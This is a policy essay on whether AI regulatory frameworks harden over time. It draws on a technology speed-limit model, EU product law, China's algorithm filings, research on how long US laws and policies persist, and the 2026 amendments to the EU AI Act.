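*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. People can find out by using it more widely (learning by doing), which risks spreading something dangerous, or by letting time pass (learning by waiting), which delays any benefits.

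An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose full use of a technology is worth 10 a year to society if the technology is good and −30 a year if it is bad, and the probability that it is good is 0.8. The expected value of using it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 over two years. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good, society should wait. It gets nothing in the first year, but in the second it uses the technology only if it is good, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

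If people can learn whether a technology is good or bad only by using it, a trial at one-tenth scale is much better than full use. The trial is worth 0.2 in the first year. In the second, society expects to gain 8 from scaling up a good technology and to lose 0.6 on average because it cannot withdraw a bad one, which brings the two-year total to 7.6. But a firm that bears only a third of the harm expects 12 from immediate full use and 8 from waiting a year to find out, so it won't wait unless someone makes it.

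Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and decides how fast to raise the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. In the example, the first-year cap is zero if waiting reveals the truth.

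They prove that no other policy in their model, including a tax, has a better worst case across the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than controlling the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. The firm tolerates more risk than society does, so whenever it prefers to hold back, society is at least as well off.

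The second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible levels. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. A government therefore would not need to bind its successors to the limit, provided they shared its aims.

The proofs assume that the firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, that the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. The assumption that scaling is irreversible fits publicly downloadable models better than chatbots that their developers can switch off. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor compliance.

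The model leaves out switching costs, its biggest omission on the question of hardening. Changing the cap is free in the model, and no firm has to retrain staff or redesign products when the cap changes. The model is therefore a good argument for wanting flexible rules, but it can't show that governments will be able to keep them flexible. The best policy in the model also changes only the level of the cap and keeps the same policy instrument throughout.

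### When only the dates move

People who think frameworks harden can make the same point about much of the evidence that they stay open. A government can move a deadline or a threshold every year without changing a rule's design, as Parliament did in the hiring software example. The EU's rescheduling of duties on high-risk systems in 2026 could be a real example of this.

Defenders of the open view can reply that a rule's design is a poor guide to its effects. If audits start in 2029 instead of 2027, firms make two years of hiring decisions with unaudited software, and later enforcement may do little for the people they rejected. A minimum wage that Congress does not raise buys less each year as prices rise. Through conversion, a law can even be used against people it was not aimed at. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of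 trade", but Hacker and colleagues recount how corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too.

The reply is right about effects, but it supports the open view less than it might seem to. People who want a rule to drift only have to block updates. If a threshold becomes useless because legislators cannot agree on a new one, its effect has changed greatly, but this is better evidence of lock-in than of openness. A delay shows that a government can change an instrument's settings, but usually not whether it could have replaced the instrument. Of the three, conversion is the best evidence of openness, because somebody chose a new purpose for the rule and made it work.

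### What should happen if frameworks stay open

On this view, governments will keep changing the instruments and goals of their AI frameworks, as well as the settings, even after firms have paid to comply. A country might change an instrument by replacing private audits with public inspections, or change a goal by starting to use a law that protects job applicants as a way to favour domestic software companies. A change of goal may appear only in enforcement records and court rulings, because the text of the law can stay the same.

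Punctuated equilibrium predicts long quiet periods between major changes, so five years without a new instrument would be only weak evidence against the view that frameworks stay open to revision. The evidence against it would be stronger if a serious attempt at replacement failed because of switching costs while a policy window was open. The best support would come from replacements that followed an ordinary election or a critical review, without a disaster to force them.

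## The view that older law had already set the path

A third view holds that the path was set before the first AI rules, which is where the other two views start. The officials who drafted those rules inherited agencies, procedures and definitions that had existed for years. Governments had therefore settled many apparent choices about AI when they decided how to regulate toys, websites and bank loans. If so, the first AI rules were more a result of the path than a cause of it, and repealing one would leave most of the path in place.

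The weak form of the claim is that older law supplied many parts of the AI rules, which is hard to dispute. The strong form is that anyone drafting AI rules from the same older law would have written roughly the same ones, regardless of who held office or what happened in AI.

### Product safety and data protection in the EU

The AI Act's basic procedure comes from the law on products such as toys, lifts and machinery. European governments used to negotiate detailed technical specifications for each type of product, which was slow. In 1985 they agreed on a "New Approach", in which the law sets only the essential requirements and standards bodies work out the details. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 directives in the resulting system, most of them for specific products.

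The EU updated the system in 2008 with the New Legislative Framework. As Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, explains, it contains model provisions for use in each product law, along with rules for accrediting the bodies that check products. For a toy, the procedure works like this:

1. The law sets an essential requirement, for example that the toy must not expose children to dangerous chemicals.
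2. The manufacturer designs the toy, usually following a harmonised standard, because authorities will then presume that it complies.
3. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. For some products, an independent "notified body" has to take part.
4. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark and can sell the toy throughout the EU.
5. Market surveillance authorities inspect toys on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

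High-risk AI systems go through the same steps. For hiring software, the essential requirements include data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and the provider does its own conformity assessment. The Act extends inspectors' existing powers to AI systems largely by cross-reference. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites Article 74(1), under which "product" in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation now includes AI systems.

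Data protection law supplied other parts. An EU directive of 1995 already gave people some protection against purely automated decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept it. The GDPR also requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing before they start it. The AI Act similarly requires public bodies and some firms that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and they can build on their data protection assessment.

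The EU borrowed from product law partly because its powers are limited. It has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but it can harmonise national laws to support the single market, and the AI Act rests mainly on that power. Product law was the obvious model for a market regulation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the conformity assessments as an adaptation of product-safety law only three months after the Commission published its proposal.

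The model does not fit AI very well. The New Legislative Framework focuses on when a product first goes on sale, but a provider may update an AI system every month after that. Standards bodies also know more about chemicals than about discrimination. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questions whether harmonised standards should have law-like force when no parliament debates them and the Official Journal does not print their full text. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the Act began as product-safety law and that the European Parliament pushed to add fundamental rights, against pressure from the Commission. Product law therefore settled the procedure, but legislators still had to fight over the Act's purpose.

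### Online content control in China

In China, the older law governed what people may read and post online. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, followed the terms and provisions of the country's AI rules back to their origins. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which regulators signed in December 2021, go back to official alarm that the Communist Party was losing its ability to decide which stories people saw on Toutiao, a news app that used algorithms to choose stories for its readers. These rules do not use the term "artificial intelligence". They require platforms to be able to adjust lists of top searches by hand so that the lists fit "mainstream value orientations".

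The filing system is older still. Since 2000, Chinese websites have needed either a licence or a filing with the authorities. In 2018, regulators began to require security assessments from online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The 2021 rules use the same test to decide which services must enter their algorithms in a new registry. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the 2023 measures on generative AI direct providers to that registry. A company that launches a popular chatbot in China today therefore files under the 2021 rules, which regulators wrote for news feeds.

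The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been in charge throughout. It already policed online content when it drafted the algorithm rules, and it now runs the filings and assessments. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against unlawful AI services, including those that had failed to file. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compared the registry to scaffolding that makes each new regulation easier to build. This is the kind of feedback Pierson described, because the system is already set up and officials know the procedure.

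Sheehan also found provisions that did not come from content control. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms put couriers in danger, and within a year public outcry had led to protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more sinister "deepfakes". Chinese experts also studied foreign ideas, including New York City's work on algorithmic transparency. Content control explains who wrote the rules and how services register, but it explains much less of the rules' other content.

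### Agencies and states in the United States

American AI policy relies on regulators that Congress created for other purposes. A bank that uses machine learning to refuse a loan has to tell the applicant why, as credit discrimination law has required since the 1970s. The Food and Drug Administration reviews diagnostic software as a medical device. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on existing regulators too. Chun and colleagues count over 100 tasks in it for more than 50 federal bodies, and most of those tasks extended existing laws and powers. Donald Trump had very different goals and revoked the order, but his administration also kept the existing regulators. The framework that the White House published in March 2026 discourages Congress from creating an AI regulator, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

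The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied the voluntary part. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its 2014 cybersecurity framework gave organisations a common list of tasks for managing risk, which they could choose to adopt. Its 2023 framework for AI risk takes the same form, with tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

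The US Constitution lets states legislate on consumer protection, employment and insurance unless federal law overrides them, so they can regulate AI when Congress does not. Colorado did so in 2024 with a law that sorts AI systems by risk. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, notes that it resembles the EU's AI Act more than the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed rights that developers should respect. But Colorado's legislators placed the law within the state's existing consumer protection act and left enforcement to the attorney general.

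### Bradford's three models

The best-known account of these national differences is *Digital Empires* (2023) by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In an extract published by ProMarket (2024), she describes a market-driven model in the United States, a state-driven model in China and a rights-driven model in the EU. She attributes them to different theories of how markets, the state, and individual and collective rights should relate. Her explanation is mainly about ideas, while the view in this section is about the agencies and procedures that older laws left behind. The two explanations can differ, as they do for the AI Act, whose main procedure comes from a system for selling goods across borders and which "rights-driven" only partly describes.

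Huq thinks Bradford exaggerates the contrast between the US and Europe. The American government has long subsidised its technology industry, most recently with about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing under a 2022 law. The treaties that began European integration in the 1950s were about economics and did not mention individual rights. He finds the state-driven model more convincing because political surveillance in China is much older than the internet. Citing the political scientist Minxin Pei, he reports that the authorities were watching about 3.5 of every 1,000 people before digital tools became widespread.

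The labels may also be going out of date. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan moved federal policy closer to the Chinese model, because the government now seeks influence over the whole industry, from chips to applications. By contrast, the University of Turku's comparison finds that all three jurisdictions still broadly fit Bradford's models into early 2026. It also cites the legal scholar Wenlong Li, who objects that such models miss disputes within each jurisdiction and the gap between written rules and enforcement. If CERRE is right, the federal government changed its goals within a year or so while the older law stayed much the same, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim.

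### What the view rules out

If older law fixed the path, countries with the same older law should end up with broadly similar AI rules, and major AI rules should build on earlier domestic law.

Britain and China are difficult cases for the view that older law had already set the path. Britain had the EU's product-safety and data protection law until the end of 2020 and kept most of both afterwards, yet in 2023 its government declined to write an AI statute and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles. In China, the government changed its plans although the older law had not changed. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned a general AI law for two years and dropped it from its 2025 plan, while the national legislature kept AI legislation on its own list for 2025 and 2026.

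The AI Act's late chapter on general-purpose models has no close precedent. Product law regulates goods with an intended use, and these models have no single intended use. The computing threshold and the AI Office were also new. Chun and colleagues attribute the late addition largely to ChatGPT, whose success surprised European legislators. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the AI safety movement had also influenced the wording by December 2023, and criticizes that influence for shifting the focus away from harms suffered by individuals. The chapter borrows the concept of placing something on the market, but someone who knew only EU product law in 2021 would not have predicted the chapter.

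State laws on frontier developers, such as California's SB 53, are a milder problem for this view. The federal system explains why California could act, but not why its legislators chose to regulate the companies that build the largest models, when American regulators had mostly dealt with particular uses such as lending or medicine.

Older law therefore seems to be a good guide to procedures and enforcers, especially in China, but a poor guide to the goals and scope of new rules.

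### Explaining everything afterwards

Every large country has so much older law that a researcher can find a precedent for almost any outcome. Someone who thinks older law set the path could explain the British example by Britain's own tradition of sector regulators, and may be right. But if Britain had copied the AI Act, the same person could have cited its decades under EU law.

Huq raises a similar problem with Bradford's models. Bradford presents them as central tendencies, so she can accept any counterexample as an exception, which makes the models more plausible but harder to test. The exceptions can be large, as in China. Strict control of content is one Chinese tradition, but Angela Zhang, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), describes another, in which regulators tolerated the early internet industry and intervened when problems became obvious. She sees the same tolerance towards generative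 AI. China's past regulation could therefore fit either a strict AI rule or a lenient one.

A fair prediction must be made before the law is written and must name what will carry over from older law. Predicting that an existing agency will enforce the law is too easy, since creating a new one is expensive everywhere. It is harder to predict which agency will do it. If five agencies could plausibly get the job, a random guess would be right one time in five, and random guesses in three countries would all be right only 0.8% of the time.

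The Carnegie Endowment came close to such a prediction in 2023, when it suggested that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, where the agency's expertise lay. Regulation has since moved that way, with ethics reviews from early 2026 and restrictions on AI companions from July. Other ministries share in the ethics reviews, but Legal 500 still describes the CAC as the principal regulator. The CAC has so far kept its lead even as regulation has moved beyond the subject that first gave it that lead, which is better evidence for the older-law view than another precedent found in hindsight. However, Carnegie's suggestion was cautious, and three years is a short time in which to test it.

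China's general AI law is a better test of the older-law view, because the government has not published a draft. If the view is right, the Cyberspace Administration of China should lead, and public AI services should still register through filings and security assessments. A model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences instead proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. If the government adopted both proposals, the view would be wrong about the lead regulator and the approval process, the two items it has predicted best so far.

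### Reforming the older law

If this view is right, governments never had a short early period in which they could freely choose their AI frameworks. Europe made the more important choices in its 1985 product rules, and China made them in its rules for websites around 2000, all without chatbots in mind. Governments could then have waited a few years to regulate AI without losing much freedom of choice, and had little to gain by hurrying.

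If this view is right, people who want a different framework should also spend less time on AI statutes and more on the older laws those statutes build on. In the United States, that could mean asking Congress for a new regulator. In China, it could mean moving authority away from the CAC. Europe already has an opportunity, because the Commission's 2026 work programme includes reviews of the New Legislative Framework, the standardisation system and market surveillance, which it collectively calls the European product act. Ashton reports that the consumer standards group ANEC wants to replace harmonised standards with a permanent expert body inside the Commission that could check them against fundamental rights. Industry groups broadly want to keep the present system. Because the AI Act relies on the same standards, ANEC's proposal could change how a provider of hiring software proves compliance,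 even if the Act's essential requirements stayed the same.

Such opportunities are rare, but they do occur. The EU adopted the New Approach in 1985, overhauled it in 2008 and had begun planning the next overhaul by 2026. Smaller changes can come sooner. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which rescheduled duties under the AI Act, also amended the laws on aviation safety and machinery.

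## How long laws and policies last once adopted

The EU's New Approach went 23 years without an overhaul. One case can't show whether that is typical, but researchers have traced what happened to thousands of American laws, programmes and executive orders. Their results give a starting estimate of how long AI rules might last, before any adjustment for what is special about AI.

### What a close vote changes

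In a 2023 paper, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, approval made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

Freitas-Groff used a regression-discontinuity design, comparing policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Comparing all approved policies with all rejected ones would have been misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive. A policy that got 50.5% of the vote probably had much the same support as one that got 49.5%, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result. If the two groups were alike before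 the vote, the result explains the later difference between them.

A century later, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. Many of the rejected policies passed on a later attempt, usually within the first few decades. After that, the gap between the two groups narrowed much more slowly.

The 40 points are the difference between passing and failing, not a survival rate. Suppose 100 cities narrowly approve a ban on facial recognition by the police and 100 others narrowly reject one. Thirty years later, 90 of the first group still have the ban, a survival rate of 90%. If 85 of the second group have also adopted a ban by then, winning the early vote raised the chance of having one by only 5 points, and the bans last mainly because cities want them. If only 30 have, it raised the chance by 60 points. A claim of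 path dependence requires evidence that the early vote changed the later outcome, which this gap can provide and the survival rate alone can't.

### Why most rejected policies stayed rejected

The gap was no smaller for policies that Freitas-Groff rated as important, or for those that state officials expected to have large effects on the budget, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because nobody revisits trivial policies. Excluding arguably obsolete policies widened the gap, because legislatures often repeal them. The gap was also similar across topics and political leanings.

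Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, as Pierson's account of positive feedback suggests, or that people change their minds in response to a policy. The best-fitting explanation was that policies reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and that interest then returns to normal. Few people later campaign against a law they dislike or try to revive a failed proposal they favored.

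These results support the claim that early choices last, but not the usual explanation that they last because people have invested in them. If inattention is the cause, a rule could stay in place for decades without such investment, and could be overturned quickly once people became interested again. AI rules may work differently because they can require firms to hire staff or redesign products, which many of the referendum questions probably did not.

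Policies that attracted more attention were somewhat less persistent, both those with more news coverage before the election campaign and those that directly affected more people. Freitas-Groff also found broadly similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. In Congress, however, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found a similar pattern for taxes. Legislators can adjust a tax in small steps, and they can do the same with the dates and thresholds in an AI law.

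### When a narrow defeat is only a delay

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same design to a single topic and found that supporters often recover from a defeat. They studied 1,640 referendums on preserving open land held by 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, a municipality that had narrowly rejected a proposal held, on average, 0.47 more land referendums than one that had narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more.

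Gill and colleagues infer from this that nearly half of municipalities try again after a defeat and more than a quarter succeed. But the figures are differences between two groups, so part of them could come from the winners holding fewer votes. It is also unclear from the data whether the second proposal concerned the same land. When a proposal lost by less than 10 points, the margin improved by about 11 points at the next attempt. Voters may have got used to the idea, or the first result may have been unusually bad and the second closer to normal.

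The two studies are consistent because they cover different periods. On the day after the vote, all of the approved policies and none of the rejected ones have passed, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If a quarter of the rejected ones pass within five years, the gap is still 75 points, which is easily compatible with a gap of 40 a century later. Gill and colleagues also found that land conservation funding in places that first rejected it never caught up, on average, with funding in places that approved it.

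In Freitas-Groff's data, too, rejections were reversed more often than approvals. After a century, nearly 40% of the rejected policies were in force, and a little over 20% of the approved ones were not. Opponents of an AI law may therefore have to defeat it several times, while a single win may be enough for its supporters. California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, but SB 53, which covers some of the same companies, passed the following year.

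### Repeal and amendment in Congress

Most AI rules come from legislatures and officials, so evidence on ordinary legislation is more relevant. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long US federal programmes last. Eric Patashnik, who researches why reforms endure, summarised their findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or "mutating". At these rates, 34% to 40% of programmes would end or mutate in their first decade. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years. Programmes that survive the first decade or so are much more likely to continue unaltered.

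Repeals also depend on who is in power. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*, examined major repeals over more than 130 years and found that they spike when a united majority takes over after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. In later work that Patashnik describes, they found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it. One reason may be that its opponents need time to regain power. Fowler and Hall (2015), in *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, found that a party that barely wins a seat is more likely than not to hold it ten years later.

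Some laws are repealed much sooner. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded health benefits for older people, in 1988 and repealed it in 1989. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* treats this as rare, because entitlements are among the hardest programmes to repeal.

Amendment follows a different pattern from repeal. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress is more likely to amend a law if a diverse coalition passed it, for example under divided government. Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws with support from only one party are more likely to be repealed than laws with the same number of votes from both. Both findings can be true if a compromise leaves everyone with something they want to adjust, while a one-party law gives the other party a reason to repeal it. If American patterns apply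 in Europe at all, the AI Act seems more likely to be amended than repealed, because it was a compromise between the European Parliament and 27 governments.

In *The Amended Statute*, Cross (2025) searched the official record of US laws and found that Congress now makes over 8,000 amendments to federal statutes each year. A law's survival is therefore weak evidence that its content has stayed the same. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 survived a decade of Republican attacks, but Patashnik notes that it lost its requirement to buy health insurance, its tax on expensive insurance plans and a board meant to control costs. In Hall's terms, the Act kept its goal but lost several of its instruments.

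### Executive orders

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but usually doesn't. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depends on both its own features and later politics. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The chance of revocation during the next presidential term was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party.

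Presidents can also amend or suspend an order without revoking it. *Between Two Fires* counts these changes along with revocations, and finds that presidents later altered half of all orders issued from 1949 to 2013.

Orders that the parties fight over can be much less stable than these averages suggest. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked this requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, looks more like these orders than like the average one. By contrast, Thrower reports in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that orders issued during conflict between the branches of government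 last longer, which she attributes to their higher quality and broader agreement.

Orders also last longer if their effects are hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky counted an order as hard to undo if it released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff, for example by selling land or declassifying documents. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. An order leasing federal land for a data centre would count as hard to undo, but one requesting recommendations on AI would not. Orders that are hard to undo can last without positive feedback, because a successor gains little from revoking, for example, an order to publish documents that are already public, even if nobody would defend the order.

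### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform did not

Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* compares reforms that lasted, such as airline deregulation, with reforms that did not. Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and controlled their fares. Congress then phased out these powers and abolished the board at the end of 1984. New airlines entered the market, and established ones spent heavily on hub airports and route networks suited to competition. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and persuade an industry that had reorganised itself to operate without it.

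The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which passed with support from both parties, cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for the cut largely by closing tax breaks. But the congressional committees that had granted the old tax breaks could still grant new ones, and the reform gave few firms a reason to make investments that depended on a simpler tax code. Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, and later added new tax breaks.

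Patashnik concludes that a reform is more durable when it leads people to make investments that are hard to reverse and weakens the institutions its opponents operate from. This supports the positive-feedback explanation more than Freitas-Groff's results do, but Patashnik's case studies are better evidence of how feedback works than of how common it is. An AI law that closed an old approval office and led firms to build new testing laboratories would resemble airline deregulation, while one that let the same ministry grant new exemptions every year would be closer to the tax reform.

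### Turning a yearly rate into a half-life

Suppose a rule faces the same rate of repeal, *h* a year, throughout its life. The chance that it is still in place after *t* years is then

*e*^(−*ht*).

Setting this equal to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.693 / *h*. The half-life is about 35 years when *h* is 2% a year and about 7 years when it is 10%.

| Yearly rate | In place after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half-life |
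|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 69 years |
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 67% | 35 years |
| 5% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14 years |
| 10% | 82% | 37% | 14% | 7 years |

The AI Act has been in force for a little over two years. A law with a half-life of 7 years has an 82% chance of lasting that long, and a law with a half-life of 35 years has a 96% chance. The Act's survival so far is therefore almost no evidence of which half-life it has.

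AI rules may also not be replaced at a constant rate, because attention to AI comes in bursts and attempts to change the rules may too. For example, a rule might have a 1% chance of being replaced in each of seven quiet years and a 30% chance in every eighth year, when a policy window opens. The average is nearly 5% a year, but someone who observed only the quiet years would estimate a half-life of about 70 years. The rate could also rise as a rule ages and new systems make it less useful, or fall as firms invest in complying with it.

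On the hardening view, the repeal rate should fall as rules age, and the data on federal programmes seem to show that it does. But the average rate can fall even if no rule becomes harder to repeal. Suppose half of all rules face a constant 10% yearly rate of repeal and the other half a constant 1%. The average is 5.5% at first. After 20 years, most of the rules in the first half have been repealed, and the average among the survivors is about 2.3%. To distinguish hardening from this sorting, researchers would need to compare similar attempts to repeal the same rule at different ages.

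### How well the evidence transfers to AI

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and much of it reflects two parties taking turns in power. It is a poor guide to China, where no opposition party could take power and repeal the government's rules. It is somewhat more useful for the EU, although a new majority in the European Parliament cannot repeal a law without the agreement of member states.

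Public interest in AI is a reason to expect AI laws to persist less than the average policy decided by referendum, but people are mostly interested in the technology and a few prominent rules. Hardly anyone outside the industry follows the record-keeping duties for hiring software. Duties like these could last for decades because so few people think about them, while rules on the most powerful models could change each time public concern rises.

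Rapid technical change can alter what an AI rule does even while the rule stays in force. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. That is reasonable for a tax or a ban on a hunting method, but it would miss changes in which AI systems a computing threshold covers. The historical figures therefore probably overstate how long AI rules will keep their original effect.

A reasonable starting estimate seems to be that a general AI statute in a democracy has a 1% to 2% chance of outright repeal each year. The yearly chance of a substantial amendment should be higher than the 4% to 5% for federal programmes, because legislators are less sure what AI rules will do. The EU rescheduled duties under the AI Act about two years after it entered into force. If that counts as a substantial amendment, a law with a 5% yearly chance of one would have had only about a 10% chance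 of being amended by then, but a single case is too little evidence to establish a rate. At the repeal rates above, a country that passes an AI statute today has roughly a 67% to 82% chance of still having it in 20 years, though probably with different settings and perhaps with different instruments.

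## What the European Union could and could not change in the AI Act

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, a few days short of two years after publishing it. Most duties on high-risk systems had not yet begun, so the switching cost was about as low as it would ever be. Legislators still kept most of the Act's design, which suggests that compliance spending is not the only thing that makes a law hard to change.

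### From proposal to staged law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, had to meet requirements before sale. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly had to tell people they were dealing with AI. The proposal placed no new duties on other AI systems.

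General-purpose models did not fit these tiers, so legislators added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations. Providers have to document these models and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model above the 10²⁵ computing threshold belongs to this group.

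Parliament and the member states' governments, which vote in the Council, reached a deal in December 2023. The Official Journal published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were to begin in four stages:

- from 2 February 2025, the bans and a duty to make sure that staff understand AI
- from 2 August 2025, the duties on general-purpose models
- from 2 August 2026, most other rules, including those for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring
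- from 2 August 2027, the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, which Annex I lists.

### Seven months to an amendment

The third stage ran into trouble because member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards were also late (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several others at once.

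Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. A deal expected in late April was delayed because the negotiators disagreed about the product laws in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved the result on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

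### The amendments, item by item

The table places the main changes on the scale of settings, instruments, goals and enforcers.

| Subject | Before | After | Item changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Setting |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Setting |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 | Setting |
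| Simpler technical documents and lower maximum fines | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps", the next size up | Setting |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support it | Setting |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Existing instrument, new target |
| AI in machinery | AI Act requirements apply directly | Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law | Instrument |
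| AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office supervises if one company made both | Also if two companies in the same group made them, and for AI in the largest online platforms | Enforcer |

Some of the settings matter a good deal to the firms concerned. For most violations, a company with 500 staff and a yearly turnover of €100 million used to face a maximum fine of €15 million, because the limit was €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. As a small mid-cap, it now faces the lower of the two, which is €3 million. This change does not apply to fines for banned practices.

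The postponement will also have lasting effects. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. Suppose a firm first sells a hiring tool in October 2026. Under the old dates, the tool would have had to comply from the first sale. Now the firm can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many tools will lose this exemption because software changes often, but the delay gave firms another sixteen months to qualify for it.

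The new ban was the clearest tightening. It followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to undress women in photographs. It forbids selling systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of general image generators also break it if their systems can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, calling the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate".

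Machinery is the best example of a changed instrument. The Commission has until August 2028 to copy the AI Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers will then follow instead. Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes and leaves no record that could show why. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The regulation does require the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent, but whether it does so will depend on a text it has not yet written.

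The AI Office gained the most authority. It would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while German authorities would supervise one that a German start-up built on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure and most policing.

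### What legislators left alone

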